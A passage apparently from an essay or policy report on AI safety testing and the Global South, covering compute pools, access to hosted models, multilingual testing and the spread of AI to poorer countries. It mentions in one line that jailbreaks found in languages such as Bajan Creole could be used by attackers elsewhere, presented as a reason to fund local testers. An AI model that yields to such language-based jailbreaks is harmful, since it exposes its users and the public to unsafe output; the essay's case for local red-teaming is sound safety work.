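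The pool would help much more with open-weight models than with closed ones. To test a hosted model, a team sends it questions, and the developer's computers do most of the computing. The team needs staff, translators and permission to test without the filters. More GPUs would not provide that permission, and even Singapore has had to negotiate for access.

Local testing can also benefit people elsewhere. The UN's Scientific Panel noted in a brief published the day before the summit that models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Local speakers are most likely to notice these weaknesses. A jailbreak that a Barbadian tester finds in Bajan Creole could work just as well for an attacker in London, so developers have a selfish reason to pay such testers.

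Spreading the technology itself is riskier. Ho and colleagues suggested a partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, but pointed out that the same systems could be used dangerously. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft would profit from that. A country that buys the models before it can test them will have to rely on what the seller says about their safety.

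Not everyone in the Global South sees safety testing as the priority. Before the Geneva dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and built on human rights, development and respect for the planet's limits. A coordinator would probably lose these countries' interest if it only invited them to meetings about biological weapons. If it also helped them test the chatbots used in their own clinics, they would have a reason to stay, and it would learn about failures that testers in London and San Francisco are badly placed to find.
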